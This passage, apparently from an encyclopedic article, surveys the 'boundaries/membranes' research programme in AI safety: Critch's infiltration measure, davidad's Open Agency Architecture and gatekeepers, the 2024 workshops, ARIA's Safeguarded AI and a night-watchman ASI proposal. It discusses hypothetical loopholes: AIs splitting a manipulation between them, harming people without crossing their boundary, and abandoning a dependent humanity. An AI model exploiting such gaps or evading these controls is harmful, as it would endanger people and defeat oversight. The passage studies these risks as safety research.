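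If both models are the best of their kind and error is measured as remaining uncertainty in bits, the gap for inward influence is Critch's infiltration, calculated on the simpler model's variables. Introducing the leak in the earlier coin example would pierce the boundary, because it would raise the gap above zero. The added comparison with inaction separates leaks that an AI system causes from those that would have occurred anyway.

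A commenter had asked about seven cases, and davidad gave a verdict on each:

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the ordinary flow of information through the senses. A sound that caused damage would pierce the boundary. |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | An AI system needs separate goals for food, clean water and a hospitable atmosphere. |
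| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not a counterfactual impact. |
| Sealing someone inside their house with concrete | Probably | The model predicts that people can walk to nearby streets, and this person no longer can. Adding concrete around someone already imprisoned would make no difference. |
| Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | The person keeps the usual control over whether to accept it. |
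| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an ad they just saw | Definitely not | The trader exploits a tendency without having corrupted it. |
| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the model of normal human interaction already covers the ad's effect on decisions. |

The definition can treat the food and concrete cases differently, even though either act could kill, because the model may already include hunger. If so, it predicts starvation from what the person eats, and letting influences cross the boundary would not improve the prediction. A death through a channel that the model includes can therefore leave the measure unchanged. Davidad's separate goals for food, water and air would fill this gap, but people would have to choose those goals on other grounds.

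Another commenter pointed out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, and asked how this differs from taking in nutrients if the theory can't refer to preferences. One possible answer, based on Critch's idea of a decision rule, is that nutrients keep the cell's normal rule working, while a virus replaces it. But that difference appears only after the virus has started to take over, and a protector would need to recognise the virus before the cell lets it in.

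Davidad called advertising a weak point of the concept. An unprecedented stimulus that overwhelmed people's judgement would violate a boundary, but familiar advertising would not, though he considered it bad enough already. Two AI systems could also split a manipulation between them, with one showing the ad and the other, which had corrupted nobody, offering the trade.

Davidad said the theory needs additional criteria for psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion. One option is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Human-level AI supervisors in a sandbox would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another option is a formal criterion for deception, but this requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which he considered not entirely accurate.

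A commenter replied that the ban was probably not a realistic option, because companies and states were already using AI systems as weapons in economic competition. The ban would also complicate consent, because a system that isn't allowed to send messages can't ask a patient whether she wants an operation. A person or a weaker system would have to ask on its behalf, and would need to understand the plan well enough to explain it.

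### Harm that leaves the boundary intact

Vladimir Nesov argued in a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that closing every side channel doesn't help much against manipulation if an attacker can take over a mind through its ordinary senses. Thinking can be dangerous too, because someone who models a hostile environment in enough detail may run a harmful program in their own head. Nesov's practical solution was to live inside a sealed computation containing only safe things, perhaps until one is ready to take input. He thought the only responsible choice might be to stay blind for a very long time if a superintelligent environment did not filter its inputs to people for safety.

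Lakin agreed with much of this and replied that only defenders can be relied on to take responsibility for stopping such attacks. *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) lists ways to strengthen people's defences, including faster vaccines, strong encryption, and personal AI assistants that guard against physical threats, check contracts and negotiate. These measures suit threats that people can already describe. A person facing superhuman persuasion would need an assistant about as capable as the attacker, and it would control much of what she saw. She would have to trust the assistant not to manipulate her, so she would still face the risk it was meant to remove.

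An attacker may be able to hurt someone without reaching them. In *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, an AI system is trying to hurt a man named Steve but is not allowed to affect anything he does or experiences, or to use information from inside his membrane. It creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without telling him. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* explained that an attacker could choose these minds using the memories of someone who knew Steve before the protection began. The commenter accepted that designers could patch this hole, but compared doing so to keeping a clever AI in a box by closing only the holes that humans can find.

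A rule that protects everyone's boundaries answers part of this objection. It forbids an attacker from killing Steve's family, whether or not Steve finds out, because the killing violates their boundaries. The same rule could cover newly created minds. But an attacker might build a mind whose own internal workings make it suffer from its first moment, so that there is no earlier, intact state to violate. The commenter proposed choosing an alignment target that gives each person meaningful influence over any preferences an AI system adopts about that person. The system would then be less likely to adopt a preference for hurting Steve. This remedy relies on preferences, which Critch had hoped to treat as secondary.

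Another commenter on Lakin's post suspected that every definition of a membrane would fail in one of two ways. If the membrane is small, it is easy to describe ways to torture or destroy the person without piercing it. If she claims an entire US state as her membrane, other people must pierce it constantly, and their own membranes will overlap with hers. The theory then becomes an account of implied consent that doesn't need the membrane.

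A reply pointed out that the commenter had asserted this about all definitions without proving it. The discussion nevertheless produced a similar conjecture, also unproven, that most conditions on a membrane that ignore what is inside will either let attackers damage the inside or harm the person by restricting her too much. Davidad's verdict on food supports the worry about small membranes. However, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* does not claim to guarantee safety. Lakin thought that preserving membranes would capture "a good chunk" of safety and called this bare minimum safety. Partial protection, such as a rule that forbids stabbing people but permits starving them, is still worth having, provided nobody mistakes it for complete safety.

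Protecting boundaries too well can also do harm. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* thought that people had come to value boundaries for their own sake, and that overusing them leads to loneliness. Critch had described opening a boundary as one of the "funky things" that living systems sometimes do, and the commenter objected to treating it as an exception. Two people locked in a tiny closet, for example, can't keep any personal space but still have to get along. The commenter thought it better to ask which boundaries suit the situation and the goal. Critch comes closer to this view in his discussion of preferences in Part 3b, where he treats openness to influence as useful for cooperation.

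### Non-interference and non-domination

Some readers object that respecting every boundary sometimes seems morally wrong. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, one argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical from most points of view. Lakin conceded that the reader might have a point and suggested that the theory might need to minimise the net number of violations. This made him uneasy because it came close to utilitarianism, which he disliked. Minimising violations would let an AI system attack an innocent person if it predicted that this would prevent two attacks elsewhere. People's safety would then depend on the accuracy of its forecasts.

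Another commenter advised people enthusiastic about boundaries to read the existing philosophical literature before reinventing it, starting with libertarian ethics since Robert Nozick in the 1970s. Nozick had discussed Lakin's suggestion under the name "utilitarianism of rights". He preferred to treat rights as limits on what each person may do, even when crossing those limits would prevent more violations by others. He left open whether rights may be violated to avoid a moral catastrophe. For an AI system, "protect boundaries" could mean either never violating a boundary or making violations as rare as possible. Nozick's work distinguishes these two instructions but does not settle the case of the tyrant.

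The same commenter recommended work on republicanism, the political theory that distinguishes non-interference from non-domination. A person has non-interference if nobody meddles in her affairs, but she has non-domination only if nobody has the power to meddle at will. A slave whose kindly master always leaves him alone has non-interference but not non-domination.

This distinction helps with another objection from the comments on the *compilation*. Suppose an AI system automates the whole economy, waits until humans can no longer run civilisation themselves, then stops maintaining the machines and lets people die. It has crossed no boundary, and davidad's definition excludes failures to help. Lakin replied that people plan around promises, so a system that broke an agreement to support them would be stealing from them. His answer works only if there was an agreement, but people can come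 to depend on a service that nobody promised to continue.

A republican would object earlier, once people could no longer manage without the system, even if it kept serving them well. Measuring infiltration would not detect that loss. Infiltration would stay at zero even if an AI system had the power to cross every human boundary, as long as it never used that power. To detect domination, a formal theory would have to measure what the system could do to people and whether they could stop it.

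## The membranes research programme and its workshops

Other people turned Critch's posts into a research programme. Chris Lakin began by listing every post he could find that connected boundaries with AI safety, in his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Besides Critch, Garrabrant, davidad and Wentworth, he included Mark Miller, a computer security researcher at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies.

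Lakin preferred the word "membranes" because people also use "boundaries" for personal rules and social limits. Someone who tells her colleagues not to call after nine has set a boundary in the everyday sense, but that rule doesn't separate an inside from an outside.

Lakin (2023) suggested in his call for participants in the first workshop, *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, that the safety of agents might be "largely formalized as the preservation of their membranes". He wrote that a bacterium survives only if its membrane stays intact, and a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades it. A protector could therefore respect a bacterium without knowing its preferences. The word "largely" fits his goal of bare minimum safety.

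In object-capability security, Miller's field, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the resource and grants access to it. A text editor with a capability for only one file cannot read the rest of the disk. Similarly, Critch's electrician would carry a key that opens only the fuse box. Lakin divides a person's boundary into two similar permissions. Only that person can observe her experience, which resembles permission to read a file, and only she can control her actions, which resembles permission to write to it. Engineers can enforce a computer's permissions with cryptography, but nobody can do that for a mind. According to Lakin, Miller thinks that the danger from AI has more to do with gross imbalances of power than with AI itself, and that safety comes from good security, not from an absence of threats.

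### Boundaries in the Open Agency Architecture

Davidad proposed a more specific use for boundaries. In December 2022 he published the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. People would build a formal model of the world with help from AI systems, and would specify in the model's language what must not happen. They would keep the most capable AI isolated and take from it only plans for limited tasks over limited periods, and only if a verifier had checked that the plans met the specification.

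The plan fails if nobody can write the specification. Davidad proposed that people can, in his deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). He hypothesised that there is a set of numerical features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, such that humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe if they all stay near zero. He also hypothesised that keeping them at zero is feasible with technology that science can reach. Davidad was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's progress on boundaries. Each feature might then measure how far a given future violates someone's boundary.

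In January 2023 davidad called "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" his favourite goal for an AI system. He considered it far less ambitious than "human values" and less unnatural than corrigibility, which he also thought shifted responsibility elsewhere. He later used boundaries to address the worry that superintelligent systems might merge their values in a bargain that excluded humans. He argued that if people accept only plans that respect human boundaries, the AI systems never need to value humans for their own sake.

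According to an April 2023 explanation of the plan, which Lakin excerpted in the *compilation*, davidad expected the plan to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. An attacker or a virus comes from outside a person's Markov blanket, but a tumour grows inside it, so an AI system would have to cross the blanket to remove the tumour. Davidad accepted this limit because the hypothesis concerns only existential safety, and cancer doesn't threaten to end humanity.

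The part of this claim about pandemics requires the AI system to have a duty to protect people, as well as limits on its own actions. Under davidad's 2024 test, failing to help pierces no boundary, so a system could pass while letting a natural pandemic spread. The 2023 explanation allows for such a duty. Most items in the specification would be prohibitions, but some would describe a "pivotal process" for the AI to carry out. Critch, however, had warned that pivotal acts would violate a great many boundaries. Davidad would have to show that the plan's protective steps comply with its own prohibitions.

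A commenter on the *compilation* rejected the hypothesis outright, saying that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety. The commenter's example of the automated economy gives a reason to doubt that boundaries alone are enough. The list in davidad's hypothesis can also include other features, but each addition weakens the claim that a natural concept such as boundaries would provide most of the safety.

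Keeping the features near zero requires someone to choose a threshold, because people cross each other's boundaries slightly all the time. A reader of a 2024 dialogue between Lakin and davidad asked how much of a toxin a person may give someone before it counts as a violation, and whether breathing out carbon dioxide is acceptable. The same reader suggested taking some boundaries, such as property lines, from existing law. That would make the system easier to deploy, but observers could no longer find those boundaries by measurement alone.

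### Four people with different aims

The dialogue also showed how much the leading figures disagreed about what boundaries were for. Lakin wanted to locate and protect the boundaries of humans and other beings that matter morally. Davidad agreed with this to a first approximation. He wanted to use a division from the philosopher Garrett Cullity to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. To avoid excluding people, an AI system could use boundaries to identify the humans in its model and treat them as players in a cooperative game. Davidad thought this might work even if the system could predict people so well that it would otherwise treat them as part of the environment.

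Davidad also saw a use for boundaries outside ethics. A scientist can simplify a model of a flowing liquid by dividing the liquid into cells and tracking only what crosses their edges. Davidad thought an AI system might build better models of the world if it had a similar concept built in.

Lakin described Garrabrant as interested in boundaries throughout the world, not only around agents, because they keep causes local and events predictable. Lakin, who had not yet spoken to Critch, thought Critch hoped for a boundary protocol that would make cooperation with other agents safe for anyone who followed it. Davidad said these summaries seemed roughly right.

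These aims require different mathematics, so a result that satisfied one of the four could easily have been useless to another. Davidad shared Garrabrant's objection to the single timeline in Critch's model, but thought a record of which events can influence which others might be enough for his purposes. A protocol needs a theory of consent, while davidad's prohibitions mainly need a measure that a computer can check.

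### The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop

The first workshop, which Lakin had advertised for Austin, Texas, took place on 10–12 February 2024. He organised it with Evan Miyazono, who had recently founded Atlas Computing to develop the Open Agency Architecture. Lakin listed thirteen attendees: himself, Miyazono, davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Jeff Beck, Tushant Jha, Allison Duettmann, Alex Zhu, Adam Goldstein, Manuel Baltieri and Lisa Thiergart. The group included critics as well as enthusiasts. Demski had published the grasshopper argument against Markov blankets three months earlier, and Beck later developed the algorithm that tracks moving blankets.

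The Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund funded the meeting, with $5,000 coming from the Long-Term Future Fund. The organisers wanted to choose research directions and find experiments that could begin quickly. Their questions included how to define a boundary protocol formally and how to make Critch's definition independent of physical time.

Lakin's funding page, begun in December 2023, divided participants into "chefs", such as Critch and davidad, who would propose projects, and "cooks", who would carry them out. He asked for about $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for a month's work. In *ACX Grants Results 2024*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) awarded that amount to Lakin and Miyazono. He had mostly wanted to avoid AI alignment in that round, but his evaluators liked the pair, and he reasoned that they could choose promising projects for him.

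The grant was meant to start experiments that people would propose at the workshop, but these lost priority before the workshop began. In January Lakin wrote that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding already, and that davidad had asked him to plan a second workshop. According to messages Lakin later posted, he asked Alexander on 6 February whether the grant could pay for the second workshop if they did not use the money for projects, and Alexander agreed two days later.

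### The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop

The second workshop took place in Berkeley in April 2024. Lakin announced it as a five-day event, but Miyazono described four days, from Thursday to Sunday. The organisers invited people with stronger mathematical backgrounds and hoped to settle on a model "opinionated enough to be useful", as Miyazono put it. Few people came to both workshops. About 40% of the participants were likely to attend conferences on applied category theory, the study of how structures fit together, and another 40% conferences on artificial life. Davidad, who had asked for the workshop, could not come.

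On Friday morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, and the group decided to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. He discussed the good regulator theorem, roughly the claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. The link to boundaries is fairly direct, since a cell that keeps its membrane intact is controlling its own condition against outside disturbances. Another group tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, a related principle that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

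In *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, Sophie Libkind of the Topos Institute described a small group working slowly through Virgo's talk. They listed his key words and symbols, including a rule h: E × A → E × A, which takes the current state of an environment and an agent to the next one. The listeners interpreted this seemingly exact notation in different ways. Virgo was thinking of E and A as ordinary sets and h as a function between them, while others had more abstract structures in mind. Libkind wrote that these hidden differences made the conversations "fraught and halting". She had come to negotiate the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation", and found that the participants did not even share definitions of "system" and "dynamics".

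As a remedy, Libkind proposed that the organisers of any later workshop fix the basic definitions in advance. Participants could reopen a definition only if they had something close to a proof that they needed to. She offered definitions based on a theory by her colleague David Jaz Myers. In these definitions, every system has an interface through which it can connect to others. An interaction specifies how several interfaces join to make a larger one, and connecting the systems in that way produces a new system. Engineers similarly wire components together by their sockets without opening them.

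This would have given the group a common language, but it leaves out much of what a theory of boundary violations needs. Libkind listed time, state space and "part of the system" as ideas that still had to be defined precisely, and Critch's definition uses all three. Her systems also affect each other only through their interfaces, as they would if every boundary were perfect, so representing a leak of the kind Critch measures would need a further construction.

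The participants reserved most of Saturday for writing, because the organisers had learned from the first workshop that people need time set aside for it. Besides Libkind's post, the results included two pieces by Martin Biehl, one of them on requisite variety, and a post on nondeterminism, in which a system's present state allows several next states, with no probabilities attached. These were short accounts of work in progress. The group did not produce the agreed model the organisers had hoped for.

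In his retrospective, Miyazono wrote that he had ended up moderating much of the event, and he called his belief that he knew enough mathematics to do so an act of hubris. He credited Baltieri and Brendan Fong with taking over. He also reported finding it useful to distinguish two kinds of "boundaries". Some separate an agent's body from its surroundings, and "membrane" suits these well. Others separate the conditions in which an agent does well from those in which it does badly, and he suggested calling these "margins" or "viability regimes". Starvation is an awkward case for Lakin's proposal because a starving person leaves her viability regime while her membrane stays intact.

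Miyazono also proposed a concrete problem for later work. Suppose two groups of scientists separately model the same hospital, one from physiology and the other from the movements of staff and patients. If the first model shows a boundary violation, the problem is whether anyone can reliably find the same violation in the second. Davidad's plan would require a solution because it relies on combining many scientific models. But Miyazono warned that pursuing this problem could take the mathematics far from Critch's four-part division of the world.

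### What happened after 2024

In his final report, Lakin says that the grant paid for the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop and that he gave away what was left. He sent $4,100 to a project of Jha's, $3,000 to Baltieri to travel from Japan to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and $3,000 to Thomas Cederborg for work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries. If all of this came out of the $40,000 grant, the workshop received roughly $30,000. Lakin had expected to need about $75,000 for the event, and at most $93,392.

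After that, there was little public news of the programme. Lakin posts on LessWrong as Chipmonk, and the newest post on his index page, *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, is about two years old. He mentions no third workshop in the index or his final report, though Miyazono had discussed one with Baltieri and Fong. In 2025 Alexander asked his grantees for news, and the entry in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* contains only a statement that the workshop "was completed successfully" and a reference to a write-up.

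Several participants continued with related subjects, and people still worked on the ingredients of a safety specification, but no longer on a joint one. Virgo and Biehl discussed some of the workshop's problems on a panel in Kyoto. In September 2024 Libkind and David Spivak organised *ACT2Infer*, a workshop at the Topos Institute on expressing active inference in category theory. Goldstein and Zhu, who had attended the first boundaries workshop, took part. Beck's algorithm followed in 2025. Critch returned to boundaries in 2026 in *Schelling Goodness*, as part of an informal argument about shared morality.

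### Safeguarded AI went another way

Davidad had the best opportunity to put boundaries into practice. As a programme director at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, he launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with tens of millions of pounds to develop ideas from the Open Agency Architecture. His programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to operate only with a proof that it meets a safety specification. One example of a specification, slightly simplified, is

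P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison with doing nothing resembles davidad's test for piercing a boundary. A patient the AI system poisons counts against it, but one who would have died of cancer anyway does not. The formula leaves the model's builders to define "harmed". Harm could have been defined as a boundary violation, but the thesis never mentions Critch's boundaries, probably partly because of the planned applications. The operators of an electricity grid already know that they want to avoid blackouts, so they don't need a general theory of where a person begins and ends.

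The programme has since moved further from the original plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled the search for a team to train specialised AI systems for the gatekeeper because ordinary models would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

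Nora Ammann has succeeded davidad as director, and he is now a technical adviser. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It funds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. This version doesn't use Critch's boundaries either. ARIA's programme page gives the total budget as £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

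The programme has kept a simpler kind of boundary, closer to Miller's version of the idea than to Critch's. In November 2025 davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall was one of Critch's first examples of a boundary, but engineers decide where it goes and specify what may pass through it, so nobody has to discover the boundary or interpret consent to cross it. Ammann's main precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls access with capabilities and withstood sustained attacks by testers.

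### A night watchman for national borders

The hope of using AI to defend boundaries reappeared in 2025 in a proposal from outside the membranes programme. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) assumes that researchers have learned to align a superintelligent AI system (ASI) and suggests that the leading powers jointly build one solely to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rivals that could overpower it, and would leave ordinary crime to governments. The name comes from Nozick's minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. After writing the proposal, Neyman learned that davidad and Eric Drexler had considered a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

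Lakin commented that the proposal was related to davidad's use of boundaries and to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Both approaches would give a powerful system a short list of things to prevent and leave other questions to people. The proposal also shares a difficulty with boundaries. Another commenter asked how the night watchman would treat a Chinese decision to send police officers to Taiwan. Everyone can observe the officers crossing the strait, but the two sides dispute whether they have crossed a national border. Neyman expects the major powers to settle such cases by compromise before they build the system, and he accepts that the compromise might include an exception for Taiwan.

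Another comment returned to Critch's original problem. War is the last resort when states negotiate today, so banning it would change what each state falls back on if talks fail. The commenter thought that existing property rights without war would be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but saw no equivalent for unclaimed resources in space. States might also reject the ban if they expected to do better without it. In the earlier bargaining example, A would welcome a night watchman only if peace were worth at least the 1.5 units that A gains by threatening a raid.
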